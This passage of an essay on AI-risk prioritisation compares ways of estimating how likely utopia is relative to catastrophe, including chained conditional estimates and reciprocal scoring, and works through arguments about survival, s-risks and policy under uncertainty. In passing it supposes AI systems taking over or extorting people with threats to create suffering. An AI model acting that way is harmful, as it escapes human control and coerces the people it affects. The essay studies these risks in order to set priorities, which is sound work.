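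Discussion could improve an outcome ratio even if nobody changes their mind about the future, because it can reveal that one expert counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe and another doesn't. Discussion is less likely to resolve disagreements about what will happen, which mostly persisted through months of argument in the tournament.

### Multiplying conditional steps

Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these numbers to get the probability of the whole chain. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave his six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If the chance of utopia is 10%, that revision lowers the outcome ratio from 2 to below 1.

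Decomposition works well for some ordinary quantities. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that it made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made them less accurate otherwise. The probability of a long-run catastrophe may well meet both conditions. But decomposition helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole, and it is not clear that anyone knows much about parts such as the chance that humanity would regain control after losing it.

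Breaking a problem into steps doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million. In another case, a researcher estimating the risk of nuclear war openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

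Long chains also bias the final estimate downward. By the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which four things have already gone wrong, and she may not raise her estimate enough to reflect that. If she understates each of six steps by a tenth, the product is only 53% of what it should be. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so it misses any others. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

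The product can also be too high. If three steps each have a true probability of 5% and a forecaster gives each 10%, the product is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 8,000.

The bias partly cancels in an outcome ratio if both outcomes have the same number of steps. Suppose a forecaster understates the probability of every step by a tenth, and divides catastrophe into six steps but utopia into two. The estimate for utopia is then 81% of its correct value and the estimate for catastrophe is 53%, so the ratio of utopia to catastrophe is about 1.5 times too high. If both outcomes had six steps, the ratio would be correct.

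Some steps may also cancel in the ratio. If both outcomes require advanced AI, the probability that it arrives cancels, as it did in the AI researchers' surveys, so a forecaster can leave it out. This is decomposition's main benefit for a ratio, because it removes a source of error without adding new estimates.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts that nobody can check by comparing them with other people's answers instead of the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly dividing highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, each of which predicts another team's median answer. Teams can then find out within days how well they predicted each other's forecasts for the year 2100.

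The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment in which newspaper readers win a beauty contest by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Karger and colleagues want honest effort to be the best strategy. If the other team is thinking hard about the question, the best way to predict its answer is to think hard about it too. But if everyone expects everyone else to write 1% without thinking, writing 1% also wins. The organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

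Karger and colleagues report that scores from this method correlate highly with real accuracy, at least in the short run. But they consider it an imperfect substitute that researchers should trust only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes. For long-run futures, researchers can check whether the answers become more stable, but not whether they become more accurate.

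The method can reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance because of an argument that most people reject, and she expects the other team's median to be 2%. If the organisers score her by the squared difference from that median, she expects a penalty of about 0.03 for writing 20% and none for writing 2%. If she gives utopia a 10% chance, her honest ratio of utopia to catastrophe is 0.5, but she expects a better score for reporting probabilities that make it 5. Random assignment helps if other careful people would also find her argument convincing, because then she should expect the other team's median to be higher, but it doesn't help if she is right and nearly everyone else is wrong.

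Two teams can also make the same mistake. If both have seen the headline figure of 5% for AI catastrophe and both settle on it, they get perfect scores even if 5% is far from the truth. Karger and colleagues suggest asking each forecaster for her own estimate and her prediction of the other team's. Her own estimate is the right one for an outcome ratio, and the difference between the two shows how far she knowingly departs from the consensus.

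### A protocol for one ratio

The cheapest of these methods fit together into a procedure that one person can follow. In this example, the respondent is invented.

She first defines utopia as Weak Utopia or better on the seven-step scale, and catastrophe as a future worse than an empty universe. Extinction that leaves nothing sentient therefore counts as neither, and so does permanent disempowerment unless it leads to a future worse than an empty universe.

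She then gives her probabilities as percentages on one day and as 1-in-N odds on another, always using the same format for both outcomes. In each format she works through two lists. The short list contains utopia, catastrophe and everything in between. The long list splits utopia into Weak and Strong Utopia and catastrophe into Weak and Strong Dystopia, so both extremes have the same number of options. She then adds the two parts of each extreme together.

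| Format and list | Utopia | Catastrophe | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, short list | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Percentages, long list | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| Odds, short list | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 20 |
| Odds, long list | 1 in 8 | 1 in 100 | 12.5 |

Next, she compares the outcomes in pairs. She judges the in-between futures to be 8 times as likely as utopia, and utopia 6 times as likely as catastrophe, which implies that the in-between futures are 48 times as likely as catastrophe. But she writes 30 for that last comparison, which implies an outcome ratio of 30/8, or 3.75, instead of 6. She can revise her answers after seeing the conflict, but she also keeps the originals, because the size of the revision is evidence of how firm they were.

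Her ratios run from 2 to 20, so she reports that range along with her definitions and all the answers behind it. The range reflects only differences between ways of asking, and an error that affects all her answers would not widen it. For example, if she compresses ratios about as much as the League of Women Voters members did, with an exponent of 0.7, correcting for this would change the range to roughly 2.7 to 72.

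## Which choices among AI risk scenarios could such a ratio settle?

A range as wide as 2.7 to 72 can still settle a choice if every ratio in it favours the same option. Break-even analysis checks this by finding the ratio at which the better option changes, then testing whether a plausible error could move the estimate past it. For someone with a value ratio of 1, the future is worth having at any outcome ratio above 1, so the whole range gives the same answer. If their value ratio is 30, the break-even point lies inside the range, so the estimate doesn't settle the choice.

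The important number is the factor separating the estimated ratio from the break-even point. The table shows the chance that the true ratio lies on the other side of that point. The middle column assumes that the two probabilities have independent errors, each typically a factor of 2.7. The last column also assumes that the value ratio could be 100 times too high or too low.

| Distance from break-even | Only the probabilities are uncertain | The value ratio is uncertain too |
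|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Factor of 10 | 5% | 23% |
| Factor of 100 | 0.06% | 7% |

### Survival or better futures

MacAskill compares two ways to improve the long-run future: raising S and raising F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all value to extinction or permanent disempowerment. F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

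Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Removing all the risk would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add the missing 90% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large. In general,

relative scale = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

This is the odds of S divided by the odds of F, if we treat F as a probability. In the example, the odds are 4 and 1/9, so the result is 36. The result is above 1 exactly when S is larger than F, so knowing which of the two is larger is enough to tell which problem is bigger.

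The size of the advantage is much harder to estimate. It also depends on whether we compare complete solutions or gains of one percentage point.

| S | F | Relative scale, complete solutions | Relative scale, one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

Between the last two rows, S and F each change by only four percentage points, but the relative scale for complete solutions becomes 27 times as large. MacAskill leans towards the higher figures and settles on a relative scale of about 100.

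An outcome ratio can't replace S and F here. Suppose that surviving without reaching utopia is worth almost nothing by comparison, and that "catastrophe" means extinction or permanent disempowerment with a value near zero. The outcome ratio is 2 in all three of these cases:

| Utopia | Catastrophe | S | F | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 10.5% | 162 |
| 40% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 4 |
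| 60% | 30% | 70% | 86% | 0.4 |

In the last case, survival is the bigger problem. So if someone reports only that utopia is twice as likely as catastrophe, we can't tell which problem is bigger, let alone by how much.

If F is 10%, MacAskill's conclusion that flourishing is a bigger problem than survival holds as long as S is above 10%, even if critics are right that survival is much less likely than 80%. The median respondent at the Summit on Existential Security gave extinction or disempowerment a 25% chance, which would make flourishing the bigger problem by a factor of 27. Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate of doom would make survival the bigger problem by a factor of about 110. Most published estimates of doom are too low to reverse the conclusion on their own.

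A stronger objection is that F could be high. Some people expect that an AI aligned with human values would lead almost automatically to an excellent future. If F is 90% and S is 80%, survival is the bigger problem by a factor of 2.25. If S is 50%, the factor is 9.

*No Easy Eutopia* argues against this optimism with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors could include happiness, freedom and diversity, and a very low score on any one of them makes the future's value very low. With five factors, the average future has about 3% of the maximum value, while the best one in a thousand has about 48%. If we treat that 48% as the value of the best feasible future, F is about 6.5%.

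The model explains how a future could do well in most respects and still lose most of its value, but the number of factors is a guess. With S at 80%, five factors give a relative scale of about 57, two give 11, and one gives 4. The model also assumes that the factors are independent. If wise institutions would improve all five together, the relative scale would be closer to 4.

S and F may also be linked. MacAskill imagines two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% for F and 80% for S. But 95% of the catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so the futures saved by preventing catastrophe have an average F of only 1.9%. If we calculate the gains separately for each world and add them up, the relative scale is 185 instead of 36. MacAskill acknowledges that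 the link could run the other way. For example, if AI algorithms can become far more efficient, a takeover is more likely, but a good future could also achieve more with the same resources.

### Extinction or astronomical suffering

In the 2017 discussion where he rejected a value ratio of a million to one, Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available work on them is perhaps 10 times less effective. If both guesses are right, work on s-risks is the better choice only if an s-risk outcome would be more than 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as bad as extinction.

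This threshold compares vast suffering with extinction, whereas a value ratio compares it with utopia. Extinction is bad here because it prevents a future that might have been good. If that future would on average have been 10% as good as a utopia, an outcome 1,000 times as bad as extinction is 100 times as bad as utopia is good. If it would have been only 1% as good, the break-even value ratio falls to 10. So a low F strengthens the case for work on both s-risks and better futures, because it makes extinction less bad in both comparisons.

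Christiano's guesses could easily be wrong. If each is typically off by a factor of 2.7, the 90% range for the threshold runs from about 100 to 10,000. People can then be fairly confident in focusing on preventing extinction if they think the s-risk would be ten times as bad, or on preventing s-risks if they think it would be a million times as bad. The guesses are too rough to settle the choice for anyone in between.

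The threshold also depends on what kind of work is available. Christiano's best idea for reducing s-risks directly was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, such as threats by AI systems to create suffering. He found research to understand s-risks and find new interventions much more attractive than this direct work. If that research made work on s-risks as effective as work on extinction, the threshold would fall from 1,000 to 100.

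MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the bad future contains as much bad as the good future contains good, his value ratio is also 4 to 10. That is well below the break-even value of 100 at an F of 10%, but the top of that range equals the break-even value of 10 at an F of 1%, which is also within his range for F. He suspects that making good futures better is generally more important than work on s-risks, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce, but he is far from certain.

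Lukas Gloor argues the other side in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He thinks a view qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Below that, a view's priorities depend on its other details. His figures are close to the thresholds implied by Christiano's, but both are rough judgements, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

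Gloor explains the priority with a simple case. In 10% of futures, life on Earth continues as it is now, and in another 10%, space settlement creates astronomical suffering. One project would turn every earthbound future into a paradise without suffering. A second project would shift one percentage point of probability from the astronomical futures to the earthbound ones. Counting only suffering, the second project is better if an astronomical future contains more than 11 times as much suffering as an earthbound one. Space has room for many billions of times as much, so no plausible error in the amounts would change the answer. The answer does depend on counting only suffering, because a paradise spread across many galaxies would also contain enormous happiness.

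Gloor estimates that a near-utopia is about 40 times less likely than the other futures in which Earth-originating life settles space. His own view was closer to 100 times, but he adjusted it towards the views of more optimistic people. Most of those other futures are not catastrophes, so the estimate is not a 1 to 40 ratio of utopian to catastrophic outcomes. He expects that many of them would contain both suffering and happiness, and that futures with almost nothing but suffering are also very rare.

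### Is survival a good bet?

For people who weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, preventing extinction is good in expectation only if their E-ratio (the amount of good they expect per unit of bad) exceeds their N-ratio (the weight they give a unit of bad relative to a unit of good).

N seems to be fairly low for many people. Caviola and colleagues ran a later experiment to check whether torture had simply seemed more intense than falling in love. It described happiness and suffering as mild and equally intense. The average participant wanted about 61% of people to be happy, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one, instead of the earlier three. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

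In another experiment, participants imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no change, they rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one at 3.08. The two shifts are almost equal, which suggests an N of about 1, but participants couldn't use a seven-point scale to say that one change was a hundred times as important as the other.

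A different question can produce a far higher N. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and when asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. The sample was tiny, and people may refuse to cause pain even when they think the result would be better overall. Still, anyone who sees preventing extinction as *causing* future suffering might answer more like these participants than like those who only judged whether a world was worth having.

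Gloor adds that nobody has experienced the best happiness or the worst suffering that advanced technology could create. An N of 1.5 for mild feelings is therefore weak evidence about the N that matters most for the long-run future.

Estimates of E are no more reliable. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, makes the case for optimism. It starts with a model that extends today's world into space, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. In this model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Nobody knows which rule is right, yet the suffering of an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts 100 times as much under the second rule as under the first (1/100 of a human's instead of 1/10,000).

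Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Powerful technology would let people shape the world to their preferences. They might value many things that we care nothing about, but they seem very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if humanity died out, something worse might settle space, and that work to prevent extinction often promotes peace and international cooperation. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

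Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the paper, disputes both the values and the forecast. If no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering, as some moral views hold, then N is effectively infinite and no finite E could be high enough. On the forecast, he points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce suffering would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. He worries that people will care even less about artificial minds than about animals. That doesn't refute the argument about preferences, because people could cause enormous suffering that nobody wants while pursuing something they want more.

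Jacy Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scored arguments on both sides and combined the scores in several ways. He gave suffering and happiness equal weight, so his results don't depend on a high N. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages describe how the total varied with the method and the scores, not how likely good and bad futures are. The estimate is clearly too close to break-even to show whether the total is positive or negative.

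The following example shows what such uncertainty means for people with different values. It uses an invented estimate of 10 for E, with a 90% range from 1 to 100.

| N-ratio | Chance that E is really below N |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% |

Someone whose N is 1.5 has good reason to expect that survival is worth protecting, and someone whose N is 100 has good reason to expect that it isn't. Neither needs a precise forecast, but an N of 10 is useless for deciding whether survival is worth protecting.

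The rule for making decisions can also move the break-even point. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues for decision theories that give worse outcomes more weight than expected utility theory does, and finds that they sometimes favour extinction. One rule of this kind starts with the value of the worst outcome and then adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose utopia is worth 1 and has a 10% chance, a catastrophe worse than an empty universe is worth −1 and has a 5% chance, and everything else is worth 0. The ordinary expected value is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, which favours survival. The cautious rule gives

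−1 + 0.95² + 0.10² = −0.09

If the probability of utopia stays at 10%, the probability of catastrophe would have to fall to about 0.5% before the cautious rule favoured survival. The break-even ratio of utopia to catastrophe is then about 20 instead of 1, even though the probabilities and values of the outcomes follow the same scheme.

People who worry mainly about bad futures have only a weak reason to protect humanity now so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, according to Gloor and to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Wise and compassionate descendants would already avoid most of the suffering, and the worst futures would probably have indifferent or malicious rulers who would not make the choice well.

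A high N favours improving the futures in which humanity survives, not trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni and Gloor both oppose such attempts, even for people with a very high N, because they would be uncooperative towards people with other values. DiGiovanni adds that they could cause other global catastrophes and discredit efforts to reduce suffering.

### From the size of a problem to the next unit of work

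The relative scale describes the value of solving a problem completely, but donors and researchers have to compare what the next million dollars or the next year of work would achieve. In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* argued about whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. They repeatedly asked what anyone could do to make the future better.

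Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, going from 10 to 20 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one more person adds about 100 times as much in the smaller field. Tractability is how much progress a given proportional increase in effort brings. MacAskill thinks work on better futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors "approximately cancel out".

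With a relative scale of 100, that arithmetic makes the next unit of work on better futures about 100 times as valuable as the next unit of work on survival. But MacAskill claims only that the two are comparable in value, because he considers tractability the least certain part of the estimate. His caution is sensible, because the least favourable end of each range gives 1.9 × 10 / 100 = 0.19, which would make work on survival about five times as valuable. The most favourable end gives 9,801 × 100 / 10, or about 98,000.

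Timing could push the result outside even that range. A new field may need years to produce anything useful, and if advanced AI arrives first, the work will achieve nothing, however large the problem is. But MacAskill recalls that AI takeover also once seemed almost hopeless to work on, until early research and new organisations made it more tractable.

The estimates of neglectedness and tractability aren't independent either. Using official figures for the value of a life, MacAskill calculates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. If more of this demand turns into spending, work on survival will become less neglected. But the same demand also makes the work more tractable, because governments are easier to persuade. A mistake about how much people care would therefore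 change both estimates, and the changes would partly cancel.

A high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* bases priorities on the range of values the future could have, and puts extinction prevention first if extinction and moderately good futures are both likely and much better or worse futures are almost impossible. A commenter objected that a high extinction risk also lowers the value of the future, and that what matters is how far work can reduce the risk. If humanity faced a 20% risk in every century, it would survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk for this century alone would raise the average to only five. Prevention is worth much more if the danger is temporary, or if the work also makes later centuries safer.

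A participant in the debate week's discussion thread pointed out that many projects also affect both survival and the quality of the future. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a project that raises S by one percentage point gains 0.1% of the best feasible value. If it also raises F by a tenth of a percentage point, it gains another 0.08%. Comparing only extinction risks would then leave out almost half of the project's value.

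### Choices that can survive a hundredfold error

How robust a choice is can differ from person to person. The examples below leave out tractability and neglectedness, except that the s-risk threshold already allows for less effective work.

| Choice | Assumptions | Distance from break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Better futures over survival | S = 99%, F = 1% | Factor of 9,801 |
| Better futures over survival | S = 65%, F = 50% | Factor of 1.9 |
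| S-risks over extinction | Suffering is a million times as bad as extinction | Factor of 1,000 |
| Extinction over s-risks | Suffering is 500 times as bad as extinction | Factor of 2 |
| Survival over an empty universe | E = 1,000, N = 1.5 | Factor of 670 |
| Survival over an empty universe | E = 10, N = 4 | Factor of 2.5 |

Each of the large distances depends on an extreme assumption, such as an F of 1% or a value ratio in the millions, and those are the hardest numbers to estimate. A distance of 1,000 means little if the value ratio used to calculate it could just as well have been a hundred as a million. The comparison of better futures with survival is the most robust. If F were 30% instead of 1%, the relative scale would fall from 9,801 to 231, which is still far above break-even. But this compares only the size of the problems, and uncertainty about tractability could still change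 which work is best.

Some work needs no ratio because people on both sides of the break-even point have reason to support it. Gloor gives AI alignment as a likely example. Since an AI takeover could also lead to vast suffering, preventing one could matter to people who mainly fear suffering as well as those who hope for utopia. He also favours careful, cooperative AI policy, and systems that people can still correct after a mistake.

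Alignment work can still hurt the second group if it leads to a near miss, an AI with almost the right values whose failure creates more suffering than an ordinary takeover would. Suppose a project reduces the chance of an ordinary takeover by one percentage point but raises the chance of a near miss by a hundredth of a point. For someone who cares solely about suffering, the project is worthwhile only if a near miss would contain less than 100 times as much suffering as an ordinary takeover. Nobody can estimate that ratio well, which is why Gloor advises against building human values fully into early, possibly flawed systems.

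## Should numbers this uncertain be used at all?

Break-even analysis assumes that a rough probability is better than none. Some critics think probabilities of AI catastrophe are so rough that governments, at least, would do better without them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the probability from a reliable theory, or having a good track record.

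Car insurers can estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn much from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

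Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't help either. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under Brier scoring, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

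That conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in mostly the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to compare them under logarithmic scoring. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, a number an AI system could manage. The harder problem is whether forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, they would convince nobody.

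They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Another reason is that logarithmic scoring penalizes low forecasts severely when the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of her range. This second reason is weaker than it looks. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1 in 10,000, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the right figure for an expected-value calculation.

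### How little the evidence settles

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows that even a large dataset can leave the probability of extinction almost completely uncertain. Researchers who listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years found that the death tolls followed a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. Extending this pattern to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. But this extends the pattern seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period studied. Over that distance, those two exponents give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 30 billion.

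Nobody has a list of 13,000 small utopias to extrapolate from, so there is even less evidence for the numerator of an outcome ratio.

Modesty can also cause large errors. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might think it overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, 700 times lower. Someone equally modest about utopia and catastrophe would push both probabilities towards 5% and their ratio towards 1. titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

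The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned high estimates of existential risk, but in *High risk, low reward* he accepts them for the sake of argument. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The higher that risk is, the less valuable it is to cut this century's risk by a given number of percentage points, because the future is likely to be shorter. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5% of a century if it is 20%.

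The result reverses if the danger is temporary. Eliminating a 20% risk this century is worth one century if the risk stays at 20% afterwards, but 200 centuries if it falls to 0.1%. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. But someone who gives it even a 10% chance should value eliminating this century's risk at about 21 centuries. Her beliefs about later centuries therefore matter far more here than whether she puts today's risk at 10% or 20%.

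### What a stated number can do

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people can use probabilities to find disagreements they would miss if they used vague words. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack only a 1% chance, so her estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. The worried person had given it an 80% chance, so his estimate rises only to 10.2%.

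The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. She puts the chance of an attack at 1% and the risk after one at 1 in 1,000. That alone makes the total risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. This mistake helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called the risk negligible instead of giving numbers.

Hickman also argues that stated probabilities make people accountable and let others see how opinion changes. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened, when predictions of no invasion were still appearing in some news articles. That was a success, but on a question that resolved within months. People who estimate ratios for long-run futures can be held accountable for their short-run forecasts and for contradicting themselves, but not for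 the ratios themselves.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes the more modest claim that published estimates give policy debates a starting point. He told Luisa Rodriguez, in the interview she published with Harris, that participants in congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. With a published set of estimates, a politician can say she is much less worried than the experts and explain why. Karger compares this with surveys of professional forecasters, who have regularly predicted inflation and growth since the 1960s.

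The comparison is only partly apt, because economists learn within a year or so how accurate an inflation forecast was. Karger himself says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also accepts that policymakers find it easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives the risk than on a number from a black box. A published estimate can therefore help people discuss their disagreements even if it isn't accurate enough to act on.

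In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus also defends using rough numbers to make decisions. He argues that it is often better to guess the inputs to a decision than to guess the whole decision, because fewer biases get in. But he was writing about N-ratios, which describe a person's own values. People have some authority on how much suffering they would accept for a given amount of happiness, and none on how likely a galactic utopia is. For forecasts, the argument works best when the decision also has inputs that the decision-maker knows well, such as costs, because writing down all the inputs stops a vague feeling about one from overriding the rest.

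Toby Ord asks readers to treat his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, and says that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". His 10% for AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. He adds that even a 1% risk would make AI a key global priority. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses surprise that the factor of 3 is so small. That surprise is reasonable, because forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

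Orders of magnitude may be enough to show that a problem deserves attention, but Ord also wants to show that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that this claim depends on how large the risks are. An outcome ratio needs even more precision. If a 10% chance of utopia and a 5% chance of catastrophe could each be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 18, so even its order of magnitude is unknown.

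### A government and a funder

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden companies and researchers who never agreed to it, and "forecasters say 5%" is a poor explanation to give them. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers.

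They also think lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification. For these, they favour forecasts of milestones, like how well AI performs at real jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant track record.

Readers of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk, and that claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. One reader imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have data on the danger, but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better.

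Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote, where they argue that the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to try to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law. But it doesn't help us estimate the risk, and a government that declines to act for lack of proof still exposes its citizens to that risk, however large it is.

Another reader pointed out that judging a law requires an estimate of that law's effect, which a general probability of doom doesn't provide. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 5% because they expect governments to regulate AI, and would put it at 20% if they expected no regulation. A minister who dropped the regulation because of the 5% estimate would be making a serious mistake. An outcome ratio has the same defect, because it describes where the world is heading without estimating how much any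 particular law would change that.

Private funders and researchers can use numbers that would be far too weak to support a law, as long as they are willing to revise them. A foundation isn't forcing anyone to do anything, so it doesn't need to convince every reasonable person. If it has $10 million to spend on long-run risks, it has to divide the money somehow, and even an equal split is a bet on how the risks compare.

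Beard and colleagues agree that setting priorities among existential risks requires numbers, although they rate individual opinions low for usefulness and very low for handling uncertainty. They recommend the practice of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. A researcher could likewise report an outcome ratio of 2 with low confidence, then give more weight to a ratio of 1.5 that rested on better evidence.

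The two audiences overlap somewhat, since governments also fund research and taxpayers can't opt out of paying for it. But a research grant costs each taxpayer very little and the government can easily stop it, whereas a ban on a technology may permanently destroy businesses.

### Alternatives to a single number

The least demanding alternative is a ranking. A person might be confident only that utopia is more likely than a future worse than an empty universe. If her value ratio is 1 or less, this ranking is enough to make survival a good bet. If it is 10, she would need to know that utopia is more than ten times as likely, which she can't learn from a ranking.

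A second option is to keep a set of probabilities and act only on conclusions that all of them support. *A note against the maximality rule* describes a person who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk anywhere from 45% to 65%, and who considers no figure in that range more likely to be right than another. Under the maximality rule, she should strictly prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in her set. If the possible harm from a pause is as large as the possible benefit, a pause is worth having at 65% but not at 45%, so the rule gives no preference.

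The same method works for the long-run future. Suppose a person puts the probability of utopia between 5% and 20% and the probability of a future worse than an empty universe between 1% and 10%, and allows any combination of the two. Her outcome ratio then runs from 0.5 to 20. As with the invented panel, she can reach a verdict on survival only if her value ratio falls outside the range, and most value ratios that people are likely to hold fall inside it.

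A third option is to look for policies that do tolerably well whatever the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The payoffs below are invented. "Regret" is how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same situation.

| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
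| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | 80 |
| Incident reporting and emergency plans | +2 | −40 | 20 |
| Strict limits on AI development | −30 | −20 | 32 |

Reporting and planning beat doing nothing in both columns, so a government can choose them over inaction without estimating a probability. Their largest possible regret is also the smallest of any option. But one critic of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. If reporting and planning scored −60 in that case instead of −40, their largest regret would be 40, and strict limits would become the safer choice.

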